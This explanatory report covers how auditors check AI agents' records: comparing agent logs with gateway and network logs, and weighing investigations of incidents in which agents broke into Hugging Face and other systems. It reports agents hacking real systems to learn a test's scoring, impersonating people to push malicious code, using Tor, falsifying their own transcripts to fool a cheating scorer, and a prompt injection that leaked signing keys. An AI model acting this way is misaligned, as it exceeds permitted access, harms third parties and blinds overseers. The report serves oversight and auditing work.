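| Where someone keeps the record | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway that every action must pass | Recipient, attachment hash, time and sending account | Anything sent by another route; who approved it |
| The operating system | Programs started, files changed, exit codes | What the programs printed; events on other machines |
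| The network | Addresses contacted, times, amount of data | The contents, which encryption hides; actions inside the machine |
| The receiving party's system | The effect itself, such as an email in counsel's inbox | Who or what was using the sending account; attempts that never arrived |
| A public ledger | Amount, time and receiving address of a settled payment | Who controls the address; what the payer got in return |

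An auditor often needs both records kept near the agent, which show more about what it tried to do, and records kept near the effect, which show more about what happened. For example, a script sent the fifth email at 10:08 without going through the harness. The operating system could have logged the start of the script, and the network could have logged a connection to the mail service a moment later, but neither log would include the recipient. The gateway's log would include the recipient but might not show which program had connected. An auditor could link the three records by their matching times.

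A record kept outside the agent's harness can still belong to the firm that operates the agent. That firm runs its own gateway, machines and network, so a customer who distrusts the whole firm needs a record kept on counsel's server or a public ledger.

### Comparing two records in both directions

Let A be the set of actions in the agent's log and O the set in the outside record. An auditor computes two differences:

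```
O − A = actions in the outside record that the agent's log lacks
A − O = actions in the agent's log that the outside record lacks
```

Events that appear only in the outside record are omissions from the agent's log, while entries that appear only in the agent's log are fabrications, meaning the events never happened. A rewritten entry can show up as both, because the true version is missing from the agent's log and the false version is missing from the outside record.

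Suppose the firm's two logs for one morning look like this:

| Email | Agent's log | Gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-1 | Summary to counsel | Summary to counsel | Match |
| m-2 | Invoice to the client | Invoice to a press address | Rewritten entry |
| m-3 | No entry | Summary to an expert witness | Omission |
| m-4 | Reminder to the client | No entry | Fabrication, or an email that never left |

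Zhao requires the comparison in both directions before an auditor accepts that an operator logs every external action. Similarly, the financial auditing standard ISA 315 separates completeness from occurrence (whether the recorded events happened). O − A tests completeness, and A − O tests occurrence.

In the last row, the mail service may have rejected m-4 after the harness wrote its entry, which would make the entry wrong but not fabricated. The gateway's log may also have a gap. The auditor can conclude that the email never went out only if the gateway would have logged it being sent.

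The auditor could recognise m-2 as one altered email because both logs gave it the same identifier. Without a shared identifier, she would have to match on recipient, attachment and time, and could confuse two reminders to the same client. She should at least match each outside entry to only one entry in the agent's log, or a single delivery could appear to confirm several.

Comparing the two logs won't reveal an email missing from both, so the coverage corollary requires a record that the email could not have bypassed.

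### Testing the comparison on altered records

Dai and colleagues measured how well an outside log works with the coding agents whose records had misled so many readers. One part of the log held every request from the harness to the model and every reply, and the other held every process that started and every file that changed. They chose these two points because a harness can't get anything done without calling the model and acting on its surroundings.

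A program then compared the outside log with the harness's record. It flagged messages in the outside log that were missing from the harness's record, and text in the harness's record that had no match in the outside log. Each record format needed its own rule, 15 to 26 lines long, for splitting the file into entries, plus a short list of exceptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

The easiest test used the 28 falsified aider records. The checks found every missing reply and every invented statement.

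Two harder tests used copies of records in which a script had changed one entry. The program received one record at a time, as an auditor would, without the original for comparison. The researchers had not used the held-out records, which came from runs with DeepSeek V4, to develop their splitting rules. They fixed every rule and exception before the first run with GPT-5.5.

| Records | Omissions found | Fabrications found | Rewrites found | Total |
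|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, DeepSeek V4 | 43 of 44 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 109 of 115 |
| Rules fixed first, GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 64 of 66 |

For comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 49% of alterations when it read an earlier set of records without outside help.

The GPT-5.5 test gives better evidence about false alarms than the held-out records do, because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions for the held-out records after reading them. In the GPT-5.5 test, the addition check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The omission check correctly flagged 15, from which SWE-agent had dropped calls that the model made.

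A check that is too lenient would also flag nothing. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the outside log of a different run, and the check flagged every one. By the usual statistical calculation, zero false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3.5%. In later runs with Cline and opencode, the addition check flagged none of the 56 additional clean records. The checks found 52 of 56 alterations in those runs, a slightly lower share than in the earlier ones.

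If an operator altered one record in ten, the GPT-5.5 figures imply that a record that passed both checks would have less than a 0.5% chance of having been altered. The chance would be about 6% for a record that passed screening by Sonnet 5 alone.

It isn't clear that a reader with both records could do the program's job. When the researchers gave the outside log to their three model readers, the share of original runs in which the readers named the fault changed by two points or less. But the researchers did not ask the readers to look for alterations, so there is no direct comparison with the program yet.

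### What the comparison missed

The checks missed six alterations in the held-out records, five of which were fabrications. Three of the fabrications copied text already in the outside log, so the program found a match for them. The other two were in a user's prompt and an event entry, which the rules did not cover.

The addition check skips the prompts in a harness's record because the outside log has no independent source for them. A harness could add a line in which the lawyer tells the agent to send the email, and the check would not detect it. Anyone checking whether she had approved anything would have to consult the authorization server's grant log.

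The outside log also can't show a change to the text of a run's last tool output, because that output never goes back to the model. The one rewrite the checks missed with GPT-5.5 was a change of this kind. The logged exit code would not reveal an altered sentence in that output either.

These were short coding tasks on machines the researchers controlled, and the script that made the alterations wasn't designed to evade the checks. To check a claim about emails, an auditor would still need the gateway's log or the records on counsel's server.

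### The Hugging Face intrusion from both sides

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts, so the case shows what each could learn from its own records.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that software that uses a language model to sort security alerts had connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. The company could already describe many of the effects. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets, obtained several credentials and moved through several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face also concluded that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack.

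Hugging Face did not know who the agent belonged to. It made clear that it was guessing when it suggested that the underlying model might be a hosted one whose safeguards someone had defeated, or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Neither guess fits the explanation that emerged a few days later, that OpenAI had been running its own models internally with some safeguards switched off.

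A fuller account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. This count came mostly from the agent's logs rather than Hugging Face's. The agent worked from a machine that belonged to neither company, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's logs from that machine while stopping the attack. Investigators then matched the actions in those logs with Hugging Face's own platform logs.

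The two sets of logs together were much better evidence than either alone. The agent's logs held the commands, and the platform logs helped show which of them had affected Hugging Face. The agent's side had written the agent's logs, but OpenAI had no say in which parts Hugging Face received. Investigators recovered only some of these logs, so the figure of 17,600 is a minimum.

OpenAI made the connection through its own investigation. Its technical report dates the discovery of suspicious internal activity to 19 July. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had used and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's talk at a security conference, that Hugging Face had already done so. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face, and it told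 the public the next day. The credentials appeared in both companies' investigations, so they linked the two as the shared identifier did in the email example.

Investigators also used OpenAI's records to answer questions about scale and motive. Much of the evidence comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

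| Question | Hugging Face's account | What OpenAI's records added |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents reach? | Internal datasets, credentials and several groups of machines | They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Whose agents were they? | Unknown on 16 July | OpenAI's, using an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many took part? | A "swarm", with no count of agents | About 700 |
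| What were they trying to do? | Steal the solutions to a test they were taking | Mainly learn how the test's scoring program worked |

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the companies' first accounts described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's August report includes elements of both, so each company had probably first described the part it could see. An auditor who finds two conflicting accounts should check whether they cover the same events before deciding that one is false.

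A third observer saw much less. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an account by a threat-monitoring team, describes files that the agents left in two public repositories. The team retrieved 510 of the 544 files, but the uploads spanned under nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108, and only some of the agents' activity in those hours went through the two repositories. A high recovery rate for one source doesn't show how much of the event that source covered.

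### One alert at the AI Security Institute

Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that its own agents had gone beyond their task. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and the other two occurred in a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

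In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and posed as several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's security team learned of the problem on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran could have caught it sooner.

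The network alert showed that one machine was sending out something unusual. AISI then scanned the transcripts with software and had experts read them to find out what the agents had done and whether other runs contained similar behaviour. The count of 19 therefore depends on AISI's own records and on how well it searched them. AISI plans an outside review with METR, which would be a useful check on that number.

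Without the alert from the outside record, it might have been weeks before anyone looked at the transcripts. AISI still needed the transcripts, because from the alert alone it would have known about some odd traffic and little else. An operator that keeps only transcripts should expect to discover problems slowly, and one that keeps only an outside record should expect to have little detail to explain them.

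### Accounts that hide who acted

Most outside records identify an account, but it can be hard to tell who was using it. In the March case, it was impossible to tell whether the fourth email came from the agent or from a person using the agent's mail account.

In the AISI incident, one agent created several identities on GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, so anyone who relied on account names would have mistaken it for several people. Later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so several agents would have appeared to be one user.

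Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for a service that supplied software packages, so a log entry under that credential could have come from any of them. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, after its agents had brought the service down. At Hugging Face, the agents used ordinary users' credentials. In a log that identifies people by their credentials, the agents' actions would have appeared to be those users' own.

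Operators can avoid much of this by giving each agent, or preferably each run, its own credential. Separate credentials also make it easier to cut off one agent without stopping the rest. They wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because a receiving party can't control which credentials an intruder uses.

### Routes around the gateway

A gateway's log is evidence only about what passed through the gateway. If the firm's agent can reach a webmail site, it can send email that the gateway never handles.

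The auditor therefore needs separate evidence that no other route was open. Dai and colleagues had such evidence for their 84 GPT-5.5 runs, in which no outside connection succeeded. OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents, but they got out through an unknown flaw. A network diagram or firewall setting shows what the operator intended. A better check is to try sending a test message from the agent's machine by other routes, although this covers only the routes the tester thinks of.

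Keeping records at more than one point also helps, because an agent that avoids one may leave traces at another. The AISI agent used Tor to get past some of GitHub's network restrictions, and that traffic set off the alert. Some routes may still be unmonitored, so the auditor's finding should name the routes that were checked.

### When observers get it wrong

People can also misjudge an accurate record. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that machines in its research environment were being probed. Staff correctly traced the probing to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that the run did not need to stop. The probing may have looked normal because the evaluation was supposed to involve hacking. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

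The evidence itself can be confusing. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the events that Hugging Face's investigators reviewed were mixed with the agents' monologues and with test code that looked like malicious software. Hugging Face used a language model to separate real damage from distractions. Language models make mistakes when they read agent logs, so an investigator should confirm important findings against the affected system. For instance, if the agent's log contains a command to copy a file, the storage system's log may show whether anyone read that file at that time.

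### The privacy cost

An outside record copies information about people who have done nothing wrong. The law firm's gateway log lists everyone its agent writes to, including clients who may not want anyone to know they have a lawyer. A log of model traffic is more sensitive because it contains the case documents. In the GPT-5.5 tests, the outside log needed slightly more space than the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in the format the researchers used. Anyone who broke into that log would get most of what was in the original records.

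Sending such records to another company for analysis increases the risk. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then used a model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Operators who expect to investigate an incident should have such a model ready.

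An observer can check many claims without storing everything. To check the March policy, the auditor needs each email's recipient, time, identifier and attachment hash, but not its text. Hashing the recipient's address as well would offer weak protection, because anyone with a list of likely addresses could hash each one and look for a match. Strict limits on access and an agreed deletion date would protect the clients better.

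The receiving party may have its own reasons to refuse to share its records. Outside counsel's mail server holds the best evidence that an email arrived, but its log also covers other clients' confidential correspondence. Counsel could instead confirm the identifiers and hashes of particular emails that the auditor asks about. The auditor could then check the entries in the agent's log, but wouldn't find emails missing from it, because the auditor wouldn't know to ask about them. To find those, counsel would have to search for and list every email from the firm's agent.

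## How much can outside investigators learn from a company's records?

An investigator whom the law firm invites to read its logs can form her own view of them, so a customer no longer has to rely on the firm's interpretation. But the firm still wrote the logs, and it may also have chosen which ones to show her. She therefore has less evidence than she would with a list of emails supplied by counsel, which would come from outside the firm.

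People call both kinds of work "independent". It is clearer to ask who selects the records and who can remove text from the findings.

| Arrangement | Who selects the records | Who can remove text from the findings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company investigates itself | The company | The company | OpenAI's review of past runs, which turned up the Medicare breach |
| Invited outsiders read what the company supplies | The company, partly at the outsiders' request | The company, if the text isn't already public | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August 2026 |
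| Outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's | The outsiders, apart from agreed exclusions | The company, in narrow categories | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 |
| An official investigator uses legal powers | The investigator | The investigator, subject to the law | Air accident investigations |
| An affected party reads its own records | The affected party | The affected party | Hugging Face's platform logs |

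Only the last arrangement involves a separate observation of the events. In the others, the investigator depends on records that the company or its software wrote.

### The terms at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about the terms of their investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked with them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August 2026.

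The investigators agreed seven questions with OpenAI in advance. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

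The agreement left out some of the questions that matter most to anyone relying on OpenAI's controls. The investigators did not examine whether the safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. California has since sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

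OpenAI paid the investigators no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators could request data but had no direct access to data in OpenAI's infrastructure. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms in outline, and OpenAI could remove anything else that wasn't public. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than 100. The published report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of four companies,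 included a similar statement. Such a statement is useful because its writers saw the text before the company removed parts of it.

### How the choice of transcripts changed

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for them. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure. A search like this finds agents that did what OpenAI already knew about, but it can miss agents that organised the work or did something nobody thought to search for.

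During the second visit, the investigators tested the selection of transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board that the agents had used to communicate and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI later traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

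The investigators had already proposed a broader set of data on 3 August. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because rebuilding a complete one would take much longer. The investigators agreed on condition that they could describe the gap, which they did in their draft of 7 August. Five days later, OpenAI invited them back to study a fuller set. The right to publish limitations may have given them some leverage, though OpenAI may also just have needed the time to prepare the data.

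For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript from the cybersecurity test between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location. This rule produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. The rule is simple enough that a reader can work out what it would miss, such as an agent that joined the attack without ever touching the board.

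The new transcripts changed the findings. They showed that agents had falsified parts of their own records, and that "PHASEONE", which the investigators had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

The law firm's auditor could ask for the same kind of rule. She should request every March run in which the agent called the mail service, rather than the runs the firm considers relevant.

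### Tracing 100 messages back to their writers

OpenAI's copy of the message board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Put together, they made over 70,000 messages and files. The board and the transcripts came from different systems, so the investigators could use one to look for gaps in the other:

1. They drew 100 random messages, leaving out files, that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July.
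2. For each message, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that had posted it.
3. They counted how many messages had a matching action.

The search found the exact action for 93 of the 100 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message or the script that posted it, but not the action itself, often because part of the transcript was missing. It found no writer for the remaining message. If the transcripts had covered only half of the activity on the board, about half of the messages would have had a match.

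Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and that the agents in those transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of it. The sample is small, and by the usual statistical calculation, 93 matches in 100 are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The share of activity from agents in the transcripts could be as low as about 95%, so "well over" is slightly too confident on this evidence alone.

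Sometimes an agent's machine went back to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript. The investigators first calculated that 7.5% of the agents' running time was missing for this reason, but they thought this overstated the lost activity and settled on 3 to 4%. OpenAI removed their reasons from the report to protect its intellectual property, so readers can't check the adjustment.

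The test compares two records, as one would compare an agent's log with a gateway's, but OpenAI supplied both. If someone had deleted both a message from the board and its writer's transcript, the result would have been the same. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

The agents could have altered the board too, since they had administrator rights on the machines that held it by 19 July and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July. The investigators thought significant changes were unlikely but couldn't rule them out. Some agents also shared files through outside services, so the board wasn't their only channel.

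One outside record supports the transcripts. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access that day.

### Transcripts that agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent had deliberately falsified tool calls, so the transcript did not match what had happened. The agents believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. All the falsified calls the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise.

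The true number is probably higher. The first search for deception missed these cases, and the later search that found the 96 missed a falsification by an agent the investigators already knew about. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but careful falsification would be harder to see. They argue that if an agent had hidden its tracks completely, they would expect to have found some partly successful attempts too. The argument is reasonable, but an agent could have developed a way to do this after 13 July or in a run they didn't see.

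Agents, as well as operators, might falsify a record. In the test with aider, the researchers acted as a dishonest operator by changing the harness. At OpenAI, the agents altered the record while the harness was writing it, though the operator had no apparent wish to falsify anything. METR has since argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

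### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the three investigators could not read them in full in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read many messages and selected parts of the transcripts themselves, but they often had to trust the agents' summaries.

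The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Greenblatt later wrote that the analysts' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

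GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A future investigation could give a sample of the same questions to another company's model and to human readers, and report how often the answers differed.

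### What the report supports

| Claim | How well the investigation supports it |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack through a shared board | Very well. Messages and transcripts agree, and Hugging Face separately recorded the intrusion |
| About 700 agents took part | Fairly well. The transcripts were nearly complete, but an AI classifier did the counting |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked | Fairly well. The evidence is the agents' written reasoning, which AI analysts helped to select |
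| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Weakly. AI searches found few examples and could have missed others |
| OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes are adequate | Not at all. The investigators did not examine this |

The findings are strongest where the investigators could show that something happened, because readers can inspect the quoted message or reasoning. A finding that something rarely happened depends on how well the search worked. For example, the search for agents that thought of warning a human found between three and six, none of which gave the warning. The investigators did not measure how many such cases the search missed.

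OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It covers some matters the outside investigators did not examine, including how OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, and OpenAI used their findings in writing it. The two reports are therefore not independent confirmations of the same facts.

### Should an investigator need an invitation?

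Unlike air accident investigators, Wijk and colleagues had no legal power to demand documents and recordings, and no protection against the company editing their findings. They also had less access than METR itself had proposed in July for a full investigation, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| METR's July proposal | At OpenAI |
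|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The investigators defend working on these terms by arguing that companies may stop inviting outsiders if the consequences are too damaging. METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators did not want to discourage others from sharing evidence of misbehaviour. They write that these concerns influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with sharing unredacted reasoning and answering questions while its own investigation was still under way.

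The argument is a persuasive reason to accept the invitation. No law obliged OpenAI to admit anyone, and outsiders were reading the agents' reasoning about two weeks after the attack. But the admission about drafting also supports the critics, since an investigator with legal powers wouldn't have to worry about being invited back. When access is voluntary, a company can also invite outsiders to look at one incident and keep quiet about another, so the lack of an outside report on an incident is no evidence that it was minor.

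### What came of the September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, two people familiar with the subsequent negotiations said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

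The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October come close to the pledge. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff have desks at the company and roughly the same access as its own risk researchers. By default, the METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged conversations or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can remove only passages in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

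Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic named Accenture, that the two companies already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before.

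OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or other evidence establishes it |
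| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The first phase covers that run alone |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give assessors less access than an employee has. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak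 to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Some of the terms are still better than those of the August investigation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". If OpenAI refuses to attest to something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

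Interviews are useful only if staff feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An assessor who hears no complaints at OpenAI this winter should take this possible fear into account before concluding there are none.

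Few results are available so far. By 23 November, METR had published a report on its three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which it found several new weaknesses. METR was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, but its list of publications did not yet include a report on them.

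## What must a threat model state?

When the outside investigators compared OpenAI's transcripts with its agents' message board, they could detect transcripts that OpenAI's search had missed, but not anything that OpenAI had removed from both records. An auditor therefore has to say who might have falsified the evidence before she can say what it shows. A threat model sets this out in five parts:

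- who might falsify or withhold the evidence
- what they can reach: the entries, the signing key, the clock, the network path, or the observer that keeps a second record
- when they can reach it, during the run or only afterwards
- who might help them
- whom the auditor assumes to be honest, and what she assumes nobody can do

Each capability listed in the second part allows a different kind of falsification. An attacker who can edit the stored entries but doesn't have the signing key can delete entries from the end of the log. With the key, the attacker can write new entries that pass verification. Control of the clock allows the attacker to backdate those entries, and control of the network path allows them to withhold a checkpoint or route traffic around an observer. An attacker who can also write to the observer's record can make it match the log.

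A threat model must state whose clock the checker relies on, which is easy to forget. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the service an agent calls, such as a bank, sign a receipt for the request and publish it in a transparency log. A thief who stole the bank's key could backdate a forged receipt. For a revoked key, the checker therefore ignores the date in the receipt and uses the time the log added it, which the thief can't set. If the thief steals the key on 3 May and the bank revokes it from 10 May, the checker rejects every receipt logged under that key from 10 May onwards but still accepts forgeries logged between 3 May and 10 May.

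The third part, timing, determines which entries an auditor can still use after a break-in. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an adversary takes over the agent's machine at a particular moment. If the takeover happens at 14:00 and the last checkpoint left the machine at 13:50, only the entries up to 13:50 remain protected.

### Five published threat models

Researchers who propose ways to protect agents' records make very different assumptions about the threats. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) addresses the risk that someone tricks an agent into signing the wrong document, while other papers address the risk posed by the company that runs the agent.

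| Source | Who might cheat or be misled | What the source assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao | The agent and the team that runs it, who may leave out actions | They never invent actions, and other teams' records are accurate |
| Dai and colleagues | The harness, during the run or afterwards | It can't write to the outside log or get around it, and the operator is honest |
| *Notarized Agents* | The agent, its operator and anyone on the network path | They don't have the receiving services' keys, and at least one service is honest |
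| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Anyone who takes over the agent's machine | At least one outside safeguard survives, such as a copy of the log elsewhere |
| Sambrook and Sovio | An agent misled by text it reads or by a malicious tool server | The core of the operating system is sound, and nobody attacks the hardware physically |

Two vendors could both advertise tamper-evident records but protect the customer against different people, because each follows a different one of these designs. The last design protects a firm from its own agent, but it offers little to a customer who distrusts the firm, because the firm administers the operating system.

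Only *Notarized Agents* treats the operator as an adversary throughout, and it has to assume that the operator can't get every service to collude. If an agent buys something, a false record of the purchase would need false receipts from both the shop and the bank. The more services an action involves, the harder its record is to fake, although the paper offers no proof of this. It acknowledges that no service issues such receipts yet.

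### Who can falsify which record?

The next table applies the same questions to an email from the law firm's agent. It assumes that the harness holds the signing key, the agent can't read the key or edit the log, the firm runs the mail gateway, and an outsider receives regular checkpoints. Each cell shows whether a party could hide or misreport the email without the record revealing it.

| Who might falsify it | Signed log | Log with an outside checkpoint | Model provider's record | Gateway's record | Receiving party's record |
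|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who reaches the stored log afterwards | Partly. He can cut off the last entries, but an edit breaks a signature. | No, up to the last checkpoint. Cutting entries changes the count. | No. The provider stores it elsewhere. | No. It is on a different machine. | No. It is at a different firm. |
| The agent | Yes. It can send the email through a script that the harness doesn't log. | Yes. The checkpoint covers only logged entries. | Partly. The provider keeps the model's replies but can't see what a script does later. | No, unless it finds a route around the gateway. | No. The email still arrives, though perhaps under another name. |
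| The harness | Yes. It writes and signs the entries. | Yes. It can write a false entry before the checkpoint. | Partly. It can send the model false tool results but can't edit stored calls. | No, unless it can avoid the gateway. | No. It has no access to counsel's server. |
| The operator | Yes. It can use the key to rewrite the whole log. | Yes, but only until each checkpoint leaves the firm. | Partly. It can use a second account but can't edit stored calls. | Yes. It runs the gateway. | No, but it may not tell the auditor whom the agent emailed. |
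| The model provider | No. It doesn't have the signing key. | No. It has neither the key nor the checkpoint. | Yes. It writes and stores this record. | No. It has no access to the firm's mail system. | No. It has no access to counsel's mail system. |
| The operator and the provider together | Yes. The operator can do this alone. | Yes, until each checkpoint leaves, as the operator could alone. | Yes. The provider can edit its copy to match the firm's log. | Yes. The operator can do this alone. | No, unless counsel helps them. |

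Outside checkpoints improve fewer cells than their reputation suggests, since they help only against the outsider and the operator.

In the last row, only counsel's record is still reliable. A company that runs agents on its own model is in this position without an accomplice, as OpenAI was when its model broke into the Medicare portal. A customer of such a company should count its harness logs, gateway logs and model records as one source.

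### Who can use the signing key?

The table assumes that the agent can't read the signing key, but many deployments keep keys in ordinary files or settings that any program on the machine can read. According to Sambrook and Sovio, OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, leaked its private keys less than five minutes after it received an email with hidden instructions. An agent that can read the log's key can sign false entries just as the harness can, so the agent's row in the table would have to change.

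A hardware keystore is a chip or separate device that creates a key and signs data on request without releasing the key. An intruder therefore can't copy the key and keep using it after losing access to the machine. But the keystore signs any data sent in a valid session, whether or not the data is true.

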